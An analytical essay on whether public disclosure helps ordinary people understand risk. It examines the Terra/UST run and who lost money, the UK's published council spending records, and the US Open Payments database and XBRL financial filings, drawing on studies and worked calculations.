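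People held UST mainly because of Anchor, a savings and lending program on Terra that paid depositors 19.5 percent a year when similar programs paid 2 or 3 percent on other stablecoins. Liu, Makarov and Schoar (2023), in *Anatomy of a Run*, calculate that borrowing from Anchor, after subsidies, always cost less than the rate depositors earned. Loans that users immediately deposited back into Anchor made up between a fifth and three fifths of the total. Terraform and a foundation it had set up covered the shortfall. The foundation added 510 million UST to Anchor's reserve in February 2022, but by April the subsidy had reached $6 million a day, enough to use up 510 million in 85 days. By early May there were 18.5 billion UST, about 12 billion of them in Anchor.

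All of this was on the public ledger, but to study it Liu and colleagues had to process 228 million transactions, and they knew of no source that offered Terra's data in fully usable form. Each smart contract stored its records in its own way, and many depended on other contracts. Two analytics companies, Nansen and Flipside, taught the researchers how to process the transactions and supplied many of the labels that linked addresses to their owners. The researchers, finance professors and a colleague at MIT and the London School of Economics, did this after the crash, whereas a depositor had only a few days to get the same picture in time to use it.

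### The run of May 2022

The run began on Saturday 7 May, when two large wallets withdrew between 375 and 400 million UST from Anchor. Times are in UTC.

- Around 5 a.m., wallet A withdrew 45 million UST and sent it to Binance, a large exchange.
- Around noon, wallet B withdrew 175 million and moved it to Ethereum but did not sell. Other large wallets began to leave Anchor.
- At 9.44 p.m., Terraform took 150 million UST out of Curve, a trading program on Ethereum, as part of a planned move to a new pool.
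- At 9.48 p.m., wallet A withdrew another 85 million and sold it on Curve in a single trade, and UST fell to about 99.2 cents. Wallet B then sold 150 million, and the price fell to 97.5 cents.

Someone following the ledger could easily have taken Terraform's withdrawal for insiders getting out, though it did not make it harder for anyone to sell UST. Terraform's trading bots then pushed the price back to about 99.5 cents, and it stayed close to a dollar for two more days while Terraform and its foundation spent about $2.5 billion defending it. On the evening of 9 May, the total value of LUNA fell to that of the UST in circulation. Many holders took this as a sign that LUNA could no longer back UST, and UST dropped to 75 cents. By the end of 13 May, UST was worth less than 20 cents and the supply of LUNA had grown from under a billion to 5.89 trillion.

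Holders who wanted to leave could sell UST on an exchange or swap it for LUNA and sell that. *How Algorithmic Stablecoins Fail* (Kurovskiy and Rostova, 2023) reports that people commonly believed the swap fee was 0.5 percent. But the contract raised the fee when too many people swapped at once, and during the crash it reached 60 percent, so a holder got 40 cents' worth of LUNA for each UST. Kurovskiy and Rostova calculate that swapping would still have cost holders less than selling on an exchange, and attribute the heavy selling on exchanges to inexperience.

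That may be too harsh on the sellers. Anyone who swapped had to move the LUNA to an exchange and sell it while its price was collapsing, and Liu and colleagues think this risk deterred most depositors. They estimate that at most 700 million of Anchor's 12 billion UST went through the swap. The Anchor depositor that used the swap most was Alameda Research, a trading firm closely tied to the exchange FTX, where it had favourable access.

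### Who got out

To compare depositors, Liu and colleagues excluded intermediaries and wallets with less than 100 UST in Anchor, leaving 159,669 wallets. They sorted these by their Anchor balance on 6 May. They also gauged financial sophistication by how many exchanges each wallet had used, whether it had ever moved money to another blockchain, and how much it had traded relative to its balance. Then they valued everything in each wallet before and after the run, adjusting for money that moved in or out.

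| UST in Anchor on 6 May | Wallets | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 43,885 | 76.5% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 63,360 | 60.1% |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 40,688 | 46.3% |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 10,397 | 36.7% |
| 1 million to 10 million | 1,230 | 31.9% |
| Over 10 million | 109 | 26.6% |

Owners of the largest wallets withdrew first and had taken almost everything out of Anchor by the end of 12 May. Those with 1,000 to 10,000 UST started nearly two days later and still had about half their money in Anchor at the end of 12 May. The smallest holders, as a group, kept adding deposits until 10 May. Some small holders also bought UST on 9 or 10 May, when the price seemed to be settling below a dollar, probably hoping to profit from a recovery.

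Percentage losses understate what those purchases cost. Suppose someone with 1,000 UST, worth $1,000 at the peg, spent another $200 on UST at 80 cents and held all of it until the price reached 20 cents. They would have lost $950 of $1,200, or 79 percent. Without the second purchase, they would have lost $800 of $1,000, or 80 percent.

Wallet size mattered much more than the measured signs of sophistication. With those signs held constant, the largest wallets lost about 47 percentage points less than the smallest. Each additional exchange a wallet had used was associated with a loss about 5 points smaller, and experience moving money between blockchains with a loss about 4 points smaller. Heavy trading was associated with slightly larger losses overall, and with smaller losses only among wallets above 10,000 UST. Together, these factors explain only 12 percent of the variation in losses,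 so much depended on things the researchers could not measure, including luck.

A large balance is also a poor measure of understanding. Somebody with $10 million can watch the account all weekend or pay someone else to, while somebody with $500 may be at work or may reasonably decide that watching isn't worth the time. One person can own several wallets. The results show that small depositors left late, but not that they had looked at the ledger and misread it.

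### How much the open ledger added

Liu and colleagues argue that the run was faster because depositors could watch each other's moves on the blockchain. Wallet B's owner got money ready at noon but sold only after wallet A's big trade that night, which fits their argument. But that trade also moved the price, which anyone could follow on an exchange without reading the ledger. There was no similar currency with a private ledger to compare with Terra, so nobody knows how fast the run would have been without public records.

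Liu and colleagues cite research on conventional banks by Iyer and Puri (2012) and by Iyer, Puri and Ryan (2016), which also found that better-placed depositors got out earlier. In a conventional bank, private access is part of the explanation, and the 2016 study found smaller losses among staff and people who knew insiders. Terra's depositors could all see the same transactions, yet the better-placed ones still left earlier. That is good evidence that an open record does not by itself put small depositors on an equal footing, and investors who rely on published company accounts may also face this problem. Liu and colleagues add that transparency may even have made the differences worse. That is possible, since skilled readers could act on the ledger and others couldn't, but their data can't separate this effect from the ordinary advantages of being rich and attentive.

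An earlier recovery may have misled small depositors about UST's safety. UST lost its peg in May 2021 and, as in the 2022 crash, wealthier depositors withdrew while poorer ones added money. The price recovered that time. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later alleged that the trading firm Jump Trading had caused the recovery by buying over 62 million UST under an arrangement with Terraform. Ethereum's public ledger shows four addresses that bought 135 million UST during this episode, but not their owners' names or reasons. Depositors apparently took the recovery as proof that the system worked. In the 2022 crash, older wallets lost more than newer ones of the same size, perhaps because some of their owners remembered the 2021 recovery.

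Jump later published an analysis of the 2022 crash, using public blockchain transactions but none of its internal data. The analysis found that several large investors had left well before many smaller ones, according to BNN Bloomberg. Law360's *Jump Trading Must Face Terraform Stablecoin Fraud Claims* reports that Jump now faces most of a proposed class action by investors who accuse it of misleading them and manipulating the market. Kwon pleaded guilty to fraud in August 2025, received 15 years in prison and had to forfeit over $19 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice (2025). The courts have therefore produced some accountability, but only years after depositors could have used the information.

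### Misunderstanding, deception and gambling

Some of the people who lost money may have understood the risk and taken it. Cohney and colleagues make this point about token buyers, and would rather protect people who are mistaken than people who enjoy a gamble. At Terra, a rate several times higher than anyone else's was itself a warning, and it could still have been a sensible bet. Suppose the alternative was an account paying 3 percent, and that a collapse within the year would cost a depositor the average loss for their group and all their interest. The bet breaks even when the chance of collapse is

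(19.5 − 3) ÷ (19.5 + percentage loss)

That is about 36 percent for the largest wallets, which lost 26.6 percent, and about 17 percent for the smallest, which lost 76.5 percent. A large depositor who expected to get out early could rationally accept a risk that would have been foolish for a small one, even if both understood the system equally well.

Other depositors say they never meant to gamble. In CryptoSlate's *Terra victims' statements reveal scale of tragedy behind the numbers*, a Ukrainian who had put in his family's savings says, "I am not a speculator". Associated Press' *Crypto mogul Do Kwon sentenced to 15 years in prison* (2025) reports victims' complaints that Kwon exploited their trust to persuade them an investment was safe when it was secretly propped up with cash. People who come forward after a loss aren't a representative sample, and they have reasons to present themselves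 as cautious. But Kwon's guilty plea supports the claim that he deceived them. Reading the ledger more carefully would have helped depositors notice Anchor's visible subsidies, but it would have been much less help in detecting a secret rescue.

The ledger records what each wallet did but not what its owner believed, so it can't show how many depositors were mistaken, deceived or gambling. A survey before the crash might have shown this by asking depositors where the 19.5 percent came from and what would happen to UST if LUNA's price fell. Disclosure can also help a company in court whether or not its customers understood it. In November 2026, according to CoinLab's *Judge Tosses TerraUSD Holder's Class Action Against Coinbase*, a federal judge in California dismissed a UST holder's suit against Coinbase, partly because disclosures had covered the risks.

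## The UK's published spending records

Anyone who can open a spreadsheet can read an English council's spending file. It lists suppliers and sums in pounds, without code or anonymous addresses, and local taxpayers have a stake in how the money is spent. If publication alone can produce direct understanding, these files are a likely place to find it.

### The promise of armchair auditors

In 2010 Britain's new coalition government told central departments to publish every payment over £25,000 and asked English councils to publish every payment over £500. *Unless we change the way we think about transparency* (Frank, 2015) quotes Prime Minister David Cameron's prediction that a "whole army of effective armchair auditors" would stop ministers getting away with waste. Local Government Lawyer noted in *Pickles calls on councils to publish details of £500+ spending* that Eric Pickles, the minister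 for local government, had not made publication a legal requirement for councils. Almost all councils complied anyway, and publication became a legal duty in 2014.

Pickles also decided to close the Audit Commission, which oversaw council audits. The government's announcement, *Eric Pickles to disband Audit Commission*, said the change went "hand in hand" with the plan for armchair auditors. The government was therefore counting on volunteers for some of the scrutiny that professionals had provided.

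By November 2010, 90 councils had published their spending. A government news story, *Armchair auditors pore over council spending data* (2010), reported that the national web page linking to their files was getting well over 100 hits a day, and called this growing evidence that the army of armchair auditors existed. That is very little traffic for a country of more than 50 million people, and some of it probably came from journalists and council staff.

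### What one row leaves out

Ben Worthy, a politics lecturer at Birkbeck College in London, has done much of the research on these files. In evidence to MPs, printed in the Public Administration Select Committee's *Statistics and Open Data* (2013), he said that the data was often just the name of a company, an amount and the council department that paid. A row might look like this (the example is invented):

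```
date         2011-05-12
department   Adult Services
supplier     Oakfield Care Ltd
amount       £18,400.00
```

The payment could have bought 40 weeks in a care home at £460 a week, or 23 weeks at £800. The row doesn't include the invoice, the contract, the prices that nearby councils pay, or any indication of whether Oakfield looks after people well, all of which a reader would need to judge the payment.

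Software meant to fill the gaps can mislead. *You and whose army?* (Herbert, 2010) describes a website that sorted council payments by the supplier's industry and appeared to show that Woking Borough Council had spent £18,254 on lingerie. The amount was correct, but the payment was a refund of business rates, a tax on commercial property.

Herbert, an accounting lecturer, was hopeful about the policy but listed large omissions from the early files, including salaries, small payments, borrowing, reserves and any link between budgets and actual spending. Frank adds that the files show what a council spends but almost nothing about what residents get for it. He argues that parents care more about how well their children are taught than about the total for teachers' salaries. He found only one item that described a service, the number of parking places, in the list of data that councils had to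 publish.

### What people looked at

The National Audit Office, which scrutinises public spending for Parliament, found in *Implementing transparency* (2012) that central government had met 23 of the 25 commitments due by December 2011. The national catalogue of public data, data.gov.uk, had grown from 2,500 datasets to 7,865 in under two years.

No department reported much spontaneous demand for the standard data releases, which included spending. Between May and November 2011, 82 percent of data.gov.uk's users left after seeing only the home page or the data page. The National Audit Office took this to mean that they had not found what they wanted, though it noted that people could also reach the data through other websites.

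| Release | Use that the National Audit Office reported |
|---|---|
| Police crime map | An estimated 47 million visits, February to December 2011 |
| School performance data | 2.43 million views, September to November 2011, up 84% on a year earlier |
| Department for Education's transparency page | About 600 views a month |
| Ministry of Justice's transparency data | 0.02% of the views on the ministry's website |

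People used the popular releases to answer questions they already had. Someone moving house wants to know about crime on the new street, and a parent has to choose a school by a deadline. The government had also prepared this data for them. The police agency spent £300,000 putting recorded crimes on a map, and the education department combined scattered exam results, inspection reports and school finances in one tool for comparing schools. Both releases come fairly close to targeted transparency. Nobody had to make a decision that depended on records of a department's payments over £25,000, and the Cabinet Office, which led the policy, had not asked the public whether it wanted these records.

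Popularity still measures only the second step, opening the record. Helen Margetts, then director of the Oxford Internet Institute, told the MPs who also heard from Worthy that people might be looking at crime data to compare house prices, and that it was much less clear whether the data fed back into policing. The National Audit Office thought residents would need to know more about local police activity and resources to hold the police to account.

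Some of the interest in the crime map may also have been brief. Its 47 million visits average 4.3 million a month, but Worthy later used a figure of about 540,000. The counts may use different methods, or the first may include a rush of curious visitors at the launch. In *Committee publishes report on implementing the transparency agenda* (2012), the Public Accounts Committee named crime maps as an example of how hard it is to sustain interest after a launch.

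That committee of MPs supported openness but criticised the government for dumping "large quantities of raw data into the public domain". It singled out council spending data as very difficult to interpret, and complained that private companies providing public services could use commercial confidentiality to avoid disclosure. Two years later, according to UKAuthority's *Councils still obscuring data from armchair auditors*, the committee found that poor presentation had kept the data from improving scrutiny as intended, and that councillors themselves lacked the time and skills to scrutinise complex services.

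The quality of the data was mixed too. The National Audit Office checked 100 departmental spending files and found that 78 percent of the required fields fully met the Treasury's guidance. Most of the failures were in formatting. Plain-English descriptions might have helped lay readers most, but only four of the 11 departments whose December 2011 files the office examined clearly described every item.

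### Who used the council files

Worthy studied the council data through a survey of local authorities, interviews and freedom of information requests, according to the summary of an early version of his article, *David Cameron's Transparency Revolution*. The published version, *The impact of open data in the UK* (2015), concludes that the data produced some accountability but neither armchair auditors nor mass involvement. According to the early version, the accountability came from people already monitoring government.

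Frank reports that 60 percent of authorities in the survey described use of the data as low or very low. Worthy wrote in an article that Talk Africa republished that council spending pages averaged about 200 views, apparently per month. Businesses seemed to be the largest group of users, and the data could help them find tenders, contacts and information about competitors. Journalists used the data in short bursts, and campaign groups and charities made up 5 percent of users.

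These shares are estimates. A council can count downloads, but it usually can't tell who made them. Councils that resented the policy also had some reason to report that nobody cared about it. Worthy found that some councils suspected the government of using the data to make them look wasteful.

According to *Open data at the local level* (2015), the obstacle for most residents was a lack of time, skills or interest. *Exploring trends in local government spending through transparency declarations*, a study by government statisticians at the ONS Data Science Campus, found that the files could improve official figures, but that even specialists struggled with them because councils publish them across many different websites.

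Fraudsters also read the records. Someone who knows which companies a council pays can pose as one and ask the council to send its next payment to a new bank account. Councils detected £7 million of this kind of fraud in 2010–11, and financial controls stopped attempts worth another £20 million. The summary of the National Audit Office's report links the £7 million directly to the transparency releases, but the main text says only that fraudsters can use such data.

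### Asking a question of one's own

Residents who want to know something specific can also use freedom of information law, which since 2005 has let anyone ask a public body for information it holds. A right dating from the 1840s lets them inspect a council's accounts and the documents behind them. Worthy and Waugh (2024), in *More open, more democratic or better at hiding?*, compare the users of the published spending records, freedom of information law and the inspection right.

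| Group of users | Information requests | Spending data | Inspection rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | Public | Businesses | Journalists |
| Second | Journalists | Journalists | Campaigners and charities |
| Third | Campaigners and charities | Public | Public |

The ranking for spending data rests on Worthy's earlier research, so it doesn't independently confirm his results. Even so, the contrast with information requests is sharp. Councils received 60,000 requests in 2005, 197,000 in 2010 and 467,000 in 2017, many about allotments, parking and the state of the roads. Worthy and Waugh cite two polls in which 10 to 15 percent of people had made a request by 2022.

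The polls probably overstate how many people have made a request. If requests grew steadily between those three years and then levelled off, councils had received about 5.6 million by the end of 2022. One study that Worthy and Waugh cite estimated that councils get 70 to 80 percent of all requests, which would put the total for all public bodies at 7 or 8 million. The polls' 10 to 15 percent of British adults is between 5 and 8 million people. For that to be right, few people could have made more than one request, yet journalists and campaigners make them often. Some respondents may have counted ordinary enquiries to the council.

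The number of clicks on spending pages is also not as low as it first appears. If each of England's roughly 350 councils had 200 page views a month, they would total about 840,000 a year, more than the number of information requests. But a page view can last two seconds, while a request takes some thought to write and the council has to answer it.

People who request information are more likely to understand what they receive, because they begin with a question and usually know the background. A resident who asks how much the council spent on repairing her road last year knows which road it is and how many potholes are left. With spending data, she would have to search thousands of payments to a highways contractor, and the rows might not name any road. Worthy told MPs that requesters can also ask for things officials would rather not discuss, whereas governments choose what to release as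 open data. In Liverpool, requests revealed that councillors had had parking fines cancelled, and two stepped down.

A right to request information also has weaknesses. People have to suspect something before they can ask about it, and the answer may reach only the person who asked. UKAuthority's *FoI requests to councils almost double over decade* reports that 64 percent of councils publish no log of their responses. The law also covers private contractors poorly. Worthy and Waugh cite researchers who used 687 requests to investigate privately financed public projects and concluded that the law did little to close the accountability gap. Fewer than 10 percent of authorities noticed that information requests had increased public participation.

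Bulk data is better for finding things nobody thought to ask about, provided the reader has the skills and some authority. The Open Data Handbook's *How the UK Government Saved £4 million in 15 minutes* describes an official who used the published transactions to make that saving. Worthy and Waugh also report that council staff and councillors used the spending files. Officials could have gained these benefits from a database shared within government.

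### Whether the UK is typical

Zuiderwijk, Shinde and Janssen (2018), in *Investigating the attainment of open government data objectives*, asked whether open-data programmes around the world achieve their aims. They surveyed people taking a free online course on open government at Delft University of Technology, and kept 168 responses about 156 programmes in 61 countries. Each respondent listed a programme's aims and rated the benefits it had delivered from 1 to 5.

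Programmes that aimed at accountability scored about the same for it as programmes that did not, averaging 3.35 and 3.33 respectively. For transparency, the averages were 2.34 with the aim and 2.36 without it. None of the differences across the full sample was statistically significant, although a few were when the researchers looked separately at national and local programmes. Zuiderwijk and colleagues suggest that governments set vague aims and copy one another's programmes.

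The British experience fits this pattern, but the survey is weak evidence. About 43 percent of respondents had no involvement in the programme they rated, and all the benefits reported are respondents' opinions. A respondent who says that a programme increased transparency may mean only that it published a lot.

Usage figures from Australia are more direct evidence of low use. Nesta, a British innovation charity, reports that the Australian government's portal had published 78,798 datasets by April 2019 but had recorded only 30,462 unique visitors since 2013. Low use is not limited to Britain, though two English-speaking countries are too few to establish a worldwide rule.

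Research suggests that the spending records lacked intermediaries to make them useful to citizens. Open Data Labs' *The organisations open data can't live without* (2016) draws on projects in Indonesia and the Philippines, where civic groups turned government data into something citizens could use and influenced how governments prepared and shared it. Open Data Labs says that intermediaries were always crucial to success. "Always" may be too strong, since it was describing its own projects, but Margetts and Worthy also told MPs that citizens would depend on other people to build applications from the data.

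### A few readers informing many

Worthy notes that his low readership figures matter less if the few readers pass on what they learn, since one journalist can reach thousands of people. He found 148 articles in regional newspapers that used the phrase "spending over £500" between May 2010 and August 2012, or about five a month. His search would have missed articles that used other wording. In the articles he found, journalists tended to question councils about odd, fairly small purchases, which are easy to spot in a list but may matter little to a council's finances.

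A better example involved Southern Cross, a company that ran care homes. The website Openly Local had combined many councils' files, and a journalist used it to report how much different councils were paying the company. A resident reading only their own council's file could not have made that comparison. Readers of the article could gain mediated understanding without opening a spreadsheet, though nobody appears to have tested what they learned from it.

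Other investigators needed documents that councils don't publish. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2019) organised volunteers who used their inspection rights to obtain invoices or contracts for 22 property consultants working for 18 local authorities. One invoice showed that Leeds City Council had paid the estate agency Colliers International almost £240,000 for its part in the £19.8 million purchase of a car park, which officials had approved in private. A spending file could have given the agency's name and the amount, but the invoice linked the fee to the car park. Campaigners have similarly combined sources to score every UK council on climate policy. mySociety's *How Climate Emergency UK use FOI requests to make previously unseen datasets* explains that they used information requests to get what councils had not published.

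In *Armchair auditors are here to stay*, a government account of one of his speeches, Pickles calls scrutiny by citizen journalists and armchair auditors a triumph. But some of his best evidence came from professionals. ConservativeHome's *Pickles attacks Barnet Council* (2011) quotes him describing an audit of 30 of Islington council's 500 largest suppliers. The auditors found that the council had paid many invoices two or three times, and that four in ten of the suppliers had no formal contract. Two identical payments in a spending file might be a mistake or two months' rent, and only someone with access to the invoices can tell which.

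Eckersley, who studies local government, objects that critics of the policy assume councils should answer mainly to voters. Auditors and regulators can also hold councils to account, and they might make good use of data that residents ignore. This defence is harder to apply in England, where the government closed the Audit Commission in 2015. *Making Financial Info Accessible* (2025) reports that since then no audit regulator has been responsible for producing clear information for councillors and the public, and that oversight of council budgets is particularly low.

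## Two US disclosure laws: drug-company payments to doctors and machine-readable accounts

Most of the evidence on Britain's spending records consists of page counts and officials' opinions, with no comparison group of similar people who lacked the records. Two American disclosure laws are easier to evaluate because they applied to some people and companies before others. Congress wanted patients to know which companies were paying their doctors, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wanted small investors to be able to use company accounts as well as large investors could.

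### A public record of payments to doctors

The Physician Payments Sunshine Act of 2010 requires makers of drugs and medical devices to report nearly everything of value they give doctors, from meals to research funding. Companies began recording payments in August 2013, and the first records went online on 30 September 2014 in a searchable database called Open Payments. Each record names the doctor and the company and gives the amount, the kind of payment and any related product. Supporters hoped that patients would consider these payments when weighing their doctors' advice, and that doctors would refuse payments that might look bad.

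PALTmed's *CMS Publishes Program Year 2025 Open Payments Data* counts 17.07 million records for 2025, totaling $14.67 billion. Research accounts for $9.50 billion and doctors' own investments in the companies for $1.25 billion. The remaining $3.92 billion covers the payments that worry critics most, such as meals, travel and speaking fees.

The companies report these payments themselves. Doctors get 45 days to dispute a record before publication, but the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the database, does not settle disputes. It also does not indicate which payments might bias a doctor, and its *Open Payments* page leaves the data "open to individual interpretation". CMS's *Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Report on the Open Payments Program* (2026) lists four completed audits, 2,170 corrected or updated records and no fines. Those 2,170 records are a very small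 share of the roughly 16 million published that year, but the count depends on how thoroughly CMS checked, so it is not an error rate.

### Comparing two changes

Suppose more patients know about drug-company payments two years after the database opens. They might have learned about them from the database or from news of an unrelated scandal. Difference-in-differences is a method for separating these two effects. It takes the change among people a law newly affects and subtracts the change over the same period among similar people it does not newly affect.

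Kanter, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of the public disclosure of industry payments information on patients*, could use this method because Massachusetts, Minnesota and Vermont already had their own disclosure laws. They surveyed American adults in the last days of September 2014 and again in September 2016. More than 90 percent of the first survey's respondents answered before the database opened. Of the 3,542 people in the first survey, 2,180 completed both. The table gives the share who knew that information on payments was public.

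| | 2014 | 2016 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| States with no earlier law | 9.8% | 12.9% | +3.2 |
| States that already disclosed | 19.4% | 12.6% | −6.7 |

(The changes come from unrounded figures.) The estimated effect is

3.2 − (−6.7) = 9.9 percentage points

After adjustment for respondents' age, income, health and other characteristics, it is 9.6 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.3 to 16.9.

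Two thirds of this apparent gain in awareness comes from the fall in the comparison states. Only 196 respondents there answered this question, so the fall amounts to about 13 people. Kanter and colleagues suspect that news coverage just before the release raised awareness in those states and that people then forgot.

Difference-in-differences assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the new law, both groups would have changed by the same amount. Awareness in the newly covered states would then have dropped by 6.7 points, from 9.8 to about 3 percent. It seems at least as natural to assume that both groups would have lost the same proportion of their awareness. The comparison states lost about a third. A similar loss in the newly covered states would have taken them from 9.8 to 6.4 percent, which makes the effect 6.5 points. A simple before-and-after comparison gives 3.2 points. The database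 probably made more people aware that the information was public, but the size of the effect is quite uncertain.

The comparison states were also less open than the design implies. *From symbolism to substance* (Cheng, Duan and Zhou, 2025) reports that Minnesota released its records only to people who asked by email. If Open Payments gave Minnesotans their first usable database too, the comparison would understate the program's effect.

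### What patients knew about their own doctors

The result is much clearer for what a patient needs to know, which is whether their own doctor has taken payments. The share who said they knew this fell from 4.4 to 3.1 percent in the newly covered states and from 3.8 to 2.7 percent in the others. The adjusted effect was −0.1 percentage points, and the confidence interval rules out a gain of more than about 2 points. Two points would still be some five million adults, so the survey can't exclude a benefit to a small minority. But only about 3 percent said they knew, so this knowledge was rare whichever comparison group is used.

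Even that level may be too high, because respondents only reported whether they knew, and the survey did not check their answers against the database. Some could have been guessing, or basing their answer on a pen they remembered with a drug's name on it.

Lack of interest doesn't fully explain the result. Young, Xie and Schmidt (2017), in *Towards Patient-Centered Conflicts of Interest Policy*, told 1,005 adults that free dinners and paid lectures can influence prescribing, and 63.5 percent said knowing about such benefits would be somewhat or very important when choosing a doctor. Kanter and colleagues cite the same researchers' finding that 1.5 percent had used the database. The survey had just given people a reason to care, and calling the information important takes little effort, so the 63.5 percent figure surely overstates how many would look their doctor up. Still, the information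 was relevant to most of them, since about 65 percent of patients see a doctor who received a payment in the previous year.

Traffic figures would have given a more favorable picture. The trade magazine MM+M reported that people had viewed the first batch of data over 6 million times. The site received 2.5 million of its page views in a single week in February 2015, when it was getting attention on social media.

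A patient who finds their doctor in the database still has to decide what the payment means. Kanter and Loewenstein (2019), in *Evaluating Open Payments*, point out that a patient could take a consulting fee as a sign that the doctor is eminent. A patient who suspects bias has to decide whether to change doctors or ignore the advice, and may have no good way of judging either. Kanter and Loewenstein would rather see health insurers show the information to people choosing a doctor, or offer networks of doctors certified as not attending company-sponsored meals. That would come close to targeted transparency and give patients mediated understanding without asking them to search 17 million records.

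CMS has tried to make its site clearer. Patients in its focus groups needed more context for the data, so it added explanations and key statistics to the home page. It tested the changes by showing them to about half of visitors and comparing clicks. It could have used the same split to test understanding, by asking both groups what they could infer about a doctor from a $200 payment for meals.

### Less trust, whether or not the doctor was paid

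The same survey offers a rare direct test of the claim that openness builds trust. *US Nationwide Disclosure of Industry Payments and Public Trust in Physicians* (Kanter, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019) uses the 1,388 respondents who had kept the same doctor throughout. Each rated that doctor on five statements, for a total between 5 and 25. The average score before disclosure was 20.5. Where disclosure was new, it fell by 0.56 points relative to the comparison states, equivalent to about half the patients marking one of the five answers one step lower. Trust in the medical profession fell by 0.35 points.

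Patients reported less trust in their doctors whether or not those doctors had taken money, which is unsurprising because about 97 percent didn't know if their own doctor had. Kanter and colleagues suggest that news coverage caused the decline by concentrating on the few doctors who received very large sums. The median annual payment in 2015 was $201. The few patients who knew that their own doctor took nothing trusted that doctor 1.56 points more than patients who didn't know either way.

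A patient who learns that drug-company payments are common, and can't tell whether their own doctor accepts them, has some reason to trust that doctor less. But some of the doctors who lose trust take no payments, and the database already has the information to show this. The estimate is also uncertain. It depends on 144 people in three comparison states, so a local event in one of them could have shifted it, and it was not statistically significant when the researchers looked only at the Northeast.

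### Whether companies and doctors changed

Disclosure could also affect people who expect to be watched, even if patients never look at the data. Researchers have tested for this effect on payments and prescriptions. *Doctors' Conflict-of-Interest*, a recent review, calls the evidence on payments mixed, and much of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison group.

*The Effect of Information Disclosure on Industry Payments to Physicians* (Guo, Sriram and Manchanda, 2021) covers about $100 million in payments from 16 diabetes brands to 50,000 doctors over 29 months. Publishing the data online did not significantly change the average payment. Payments may have risen for expensive drugs and for doctors who prescribed heavily. Companies knew that publication was coming, so any cuts they made in advance would not appear in this result.

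An earlier version of that research suggested that drug companies had gained most from the database. Medical Xpress (2019) reports that the companies could now see which doctors their rivals were paying, and that they seemed to move money towards doctors loyal to them.

Cheng, Duan and Zhou (2024), in *Assessing the impact of the Physician Payments Sunshine Act*, found a clearer effect on meals. They compared Massachusetts and Minnesota with four neighbours each, using payments from four large drug companies between 2012 and 2019. After the federal law, nearly 900 fewer doctors a year accepted meals in the average neighbouring state, relative to the change in the state that already disclosed. Travel payments showed no significant change. But when the same team compared Massachusetts with Maryland over a shorter period in their 2025 paper, travel payments in Maryland fell 44 percent relative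 to Massachusetts, and meals barely changed. Cheng and colleagues conclude that Massachusetts's strict law had already reduced travel payments before the federal law arrived. That may be right, but a result that shifts from meals to travel when the comparison state and period change is not very robust. Massachusetts had also banned some gifts, so any earlier reduction there can't be attributed to disclosure alone.

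Surgeons can also be compared by specialty instead of by state. A 2007 legal settlement forced the main makers of artificial hips and knees to disclose their payments, which went mostly to orthopedic surgeons. *Impact of US industry payment disclosure laws on payments to surgeons*, by Rhee, Stanic and Ross, compares orthopedic surgeons with surgeons in other specialties, who were new to disclosure. Between 2014 and 2017 the median value of payments to the newly covered surgeons fell by 8.9 percent relative to orthopedic surgeons. In dollars it rose from $171 to $188 per surgeon, but the orthopedic median rose faster, from $247 to $301. The data begin after companies had started reporting, so the study lacks a true baseline.

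The evidence on prescriptions is somewhat more encouraging, at least for Massachusetts, which opened a searchable database in 2009. Chao and Larkin (2023) studied four years of prescriptions by 5,312 doctors and found that doctors in Massachusetts prescribed fewer of the drugs companies were marketing than similar doctors in states without disclosure. Doctors who took the largest payments did not change their prescribing. INFORMS's *Are Disclosure Laws Having an Impact on the Physician Pattern of Prescribing* describes a separate comparison with neighbouring states that found declines for statins, antidepressants and antipsychotics.

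In 2021 the federal law expanded to cover nurse practitioners, physician assistants and similar staff. Using doctors as the comparison group, Nadeem, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Sunshine Act expansion and the prescription of generic medications* that the expansion had almost no effect on the share of prescriptions that were for generic drugs.

| | Before | After | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
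| Newly covered staff | 85.00% | 87.27% | +2.27 |
| Doctors | 82.68% | 85.26% | +2.58 |

Simple subtraction gives −0.31 points, which would suggest that disclosure slightly discouraged generics, but the two groups were already on different trends before 2021, violating the parallel-trends assumption. After Nadeem and colleagues adjusted for those trends and for how ill the patients were, the estimate was +0.23 points, which they also consider too small to matter clinically.

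Some readers made good use of Open Payments. Kanter and Loewenstein report that journalists and the Justice Department have used it to identify doctors who seemed to be profiting excessively, and that researchers have linked payments to heavier prescribing of opioids, cancer drugs and many others. Before the database, outsiders had only patchy records to show how widespread these payments were. Accountability and expert knowledge improved, while the share of patients who knew about payments to their own doctor stayed at about 3 percent.

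### Accounts that a computer can read

American companies have published their accounts for decades, but until 2009 anyone who wanted to compare 500 companies had to find each figure in 500 documents or pay someone who had already done so. Large investment firms spent heavily on this work. In that year the SEC ordered companies to file their financial statements in eXtensible Business Reporting Language (XBRL) as well, starting with the largest. XBRL attaches a label to every figure so that software can recognise it:

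```
as printed    Inventories      412

as tagged     item     InventoryNet
              date     2010-12-31
              unit     US dollars
              value    412,000,000
```

The figure was already public, but a program can now collect it from every company in minutes. The SEC expected this to reduce information asymmetry, because small investors would no longer need a research department to assemble the data.

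Information asymmetry between investors is hard to observe directly, so researchers often measure the bid-ask spread. A share dealer quotes a price at which they will buy (the bid) and a higher price at which they will sell (the ask). The spread between the two covers the dealer's costs and also their losses to customers who know more than they do.

Suppose a share will turn out to be worth $49 or $51, with equal odds. Of 100 customers, ten have studied the accounts and know which, and the other 90 buy or sell at random. If the true value is $51, the ten informed customers all buy, along with 45 of the others, while 45 sell. The dealer breaks even by quoting $49.90 and $50.10:

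- loss on 55 shares sold at $50.10: 55 × $0.90 = $49.50
- gain on 45 shares bought at $49.90: 45 × $1.10 = $49.50

The same calculation works in reverse if the share is worth $49. With five informed customers, the dealer could quote $49.95 and $50.05, so doubling their number to ten doubles the spread from 10 to 20 cents. The uninformed customers bear the cost, since they pay a little more when they buy and get a little less when they sell. When spreads widen as companies publish their accounts, dealers may worry that some customers have understood the accounts better than everyone else.

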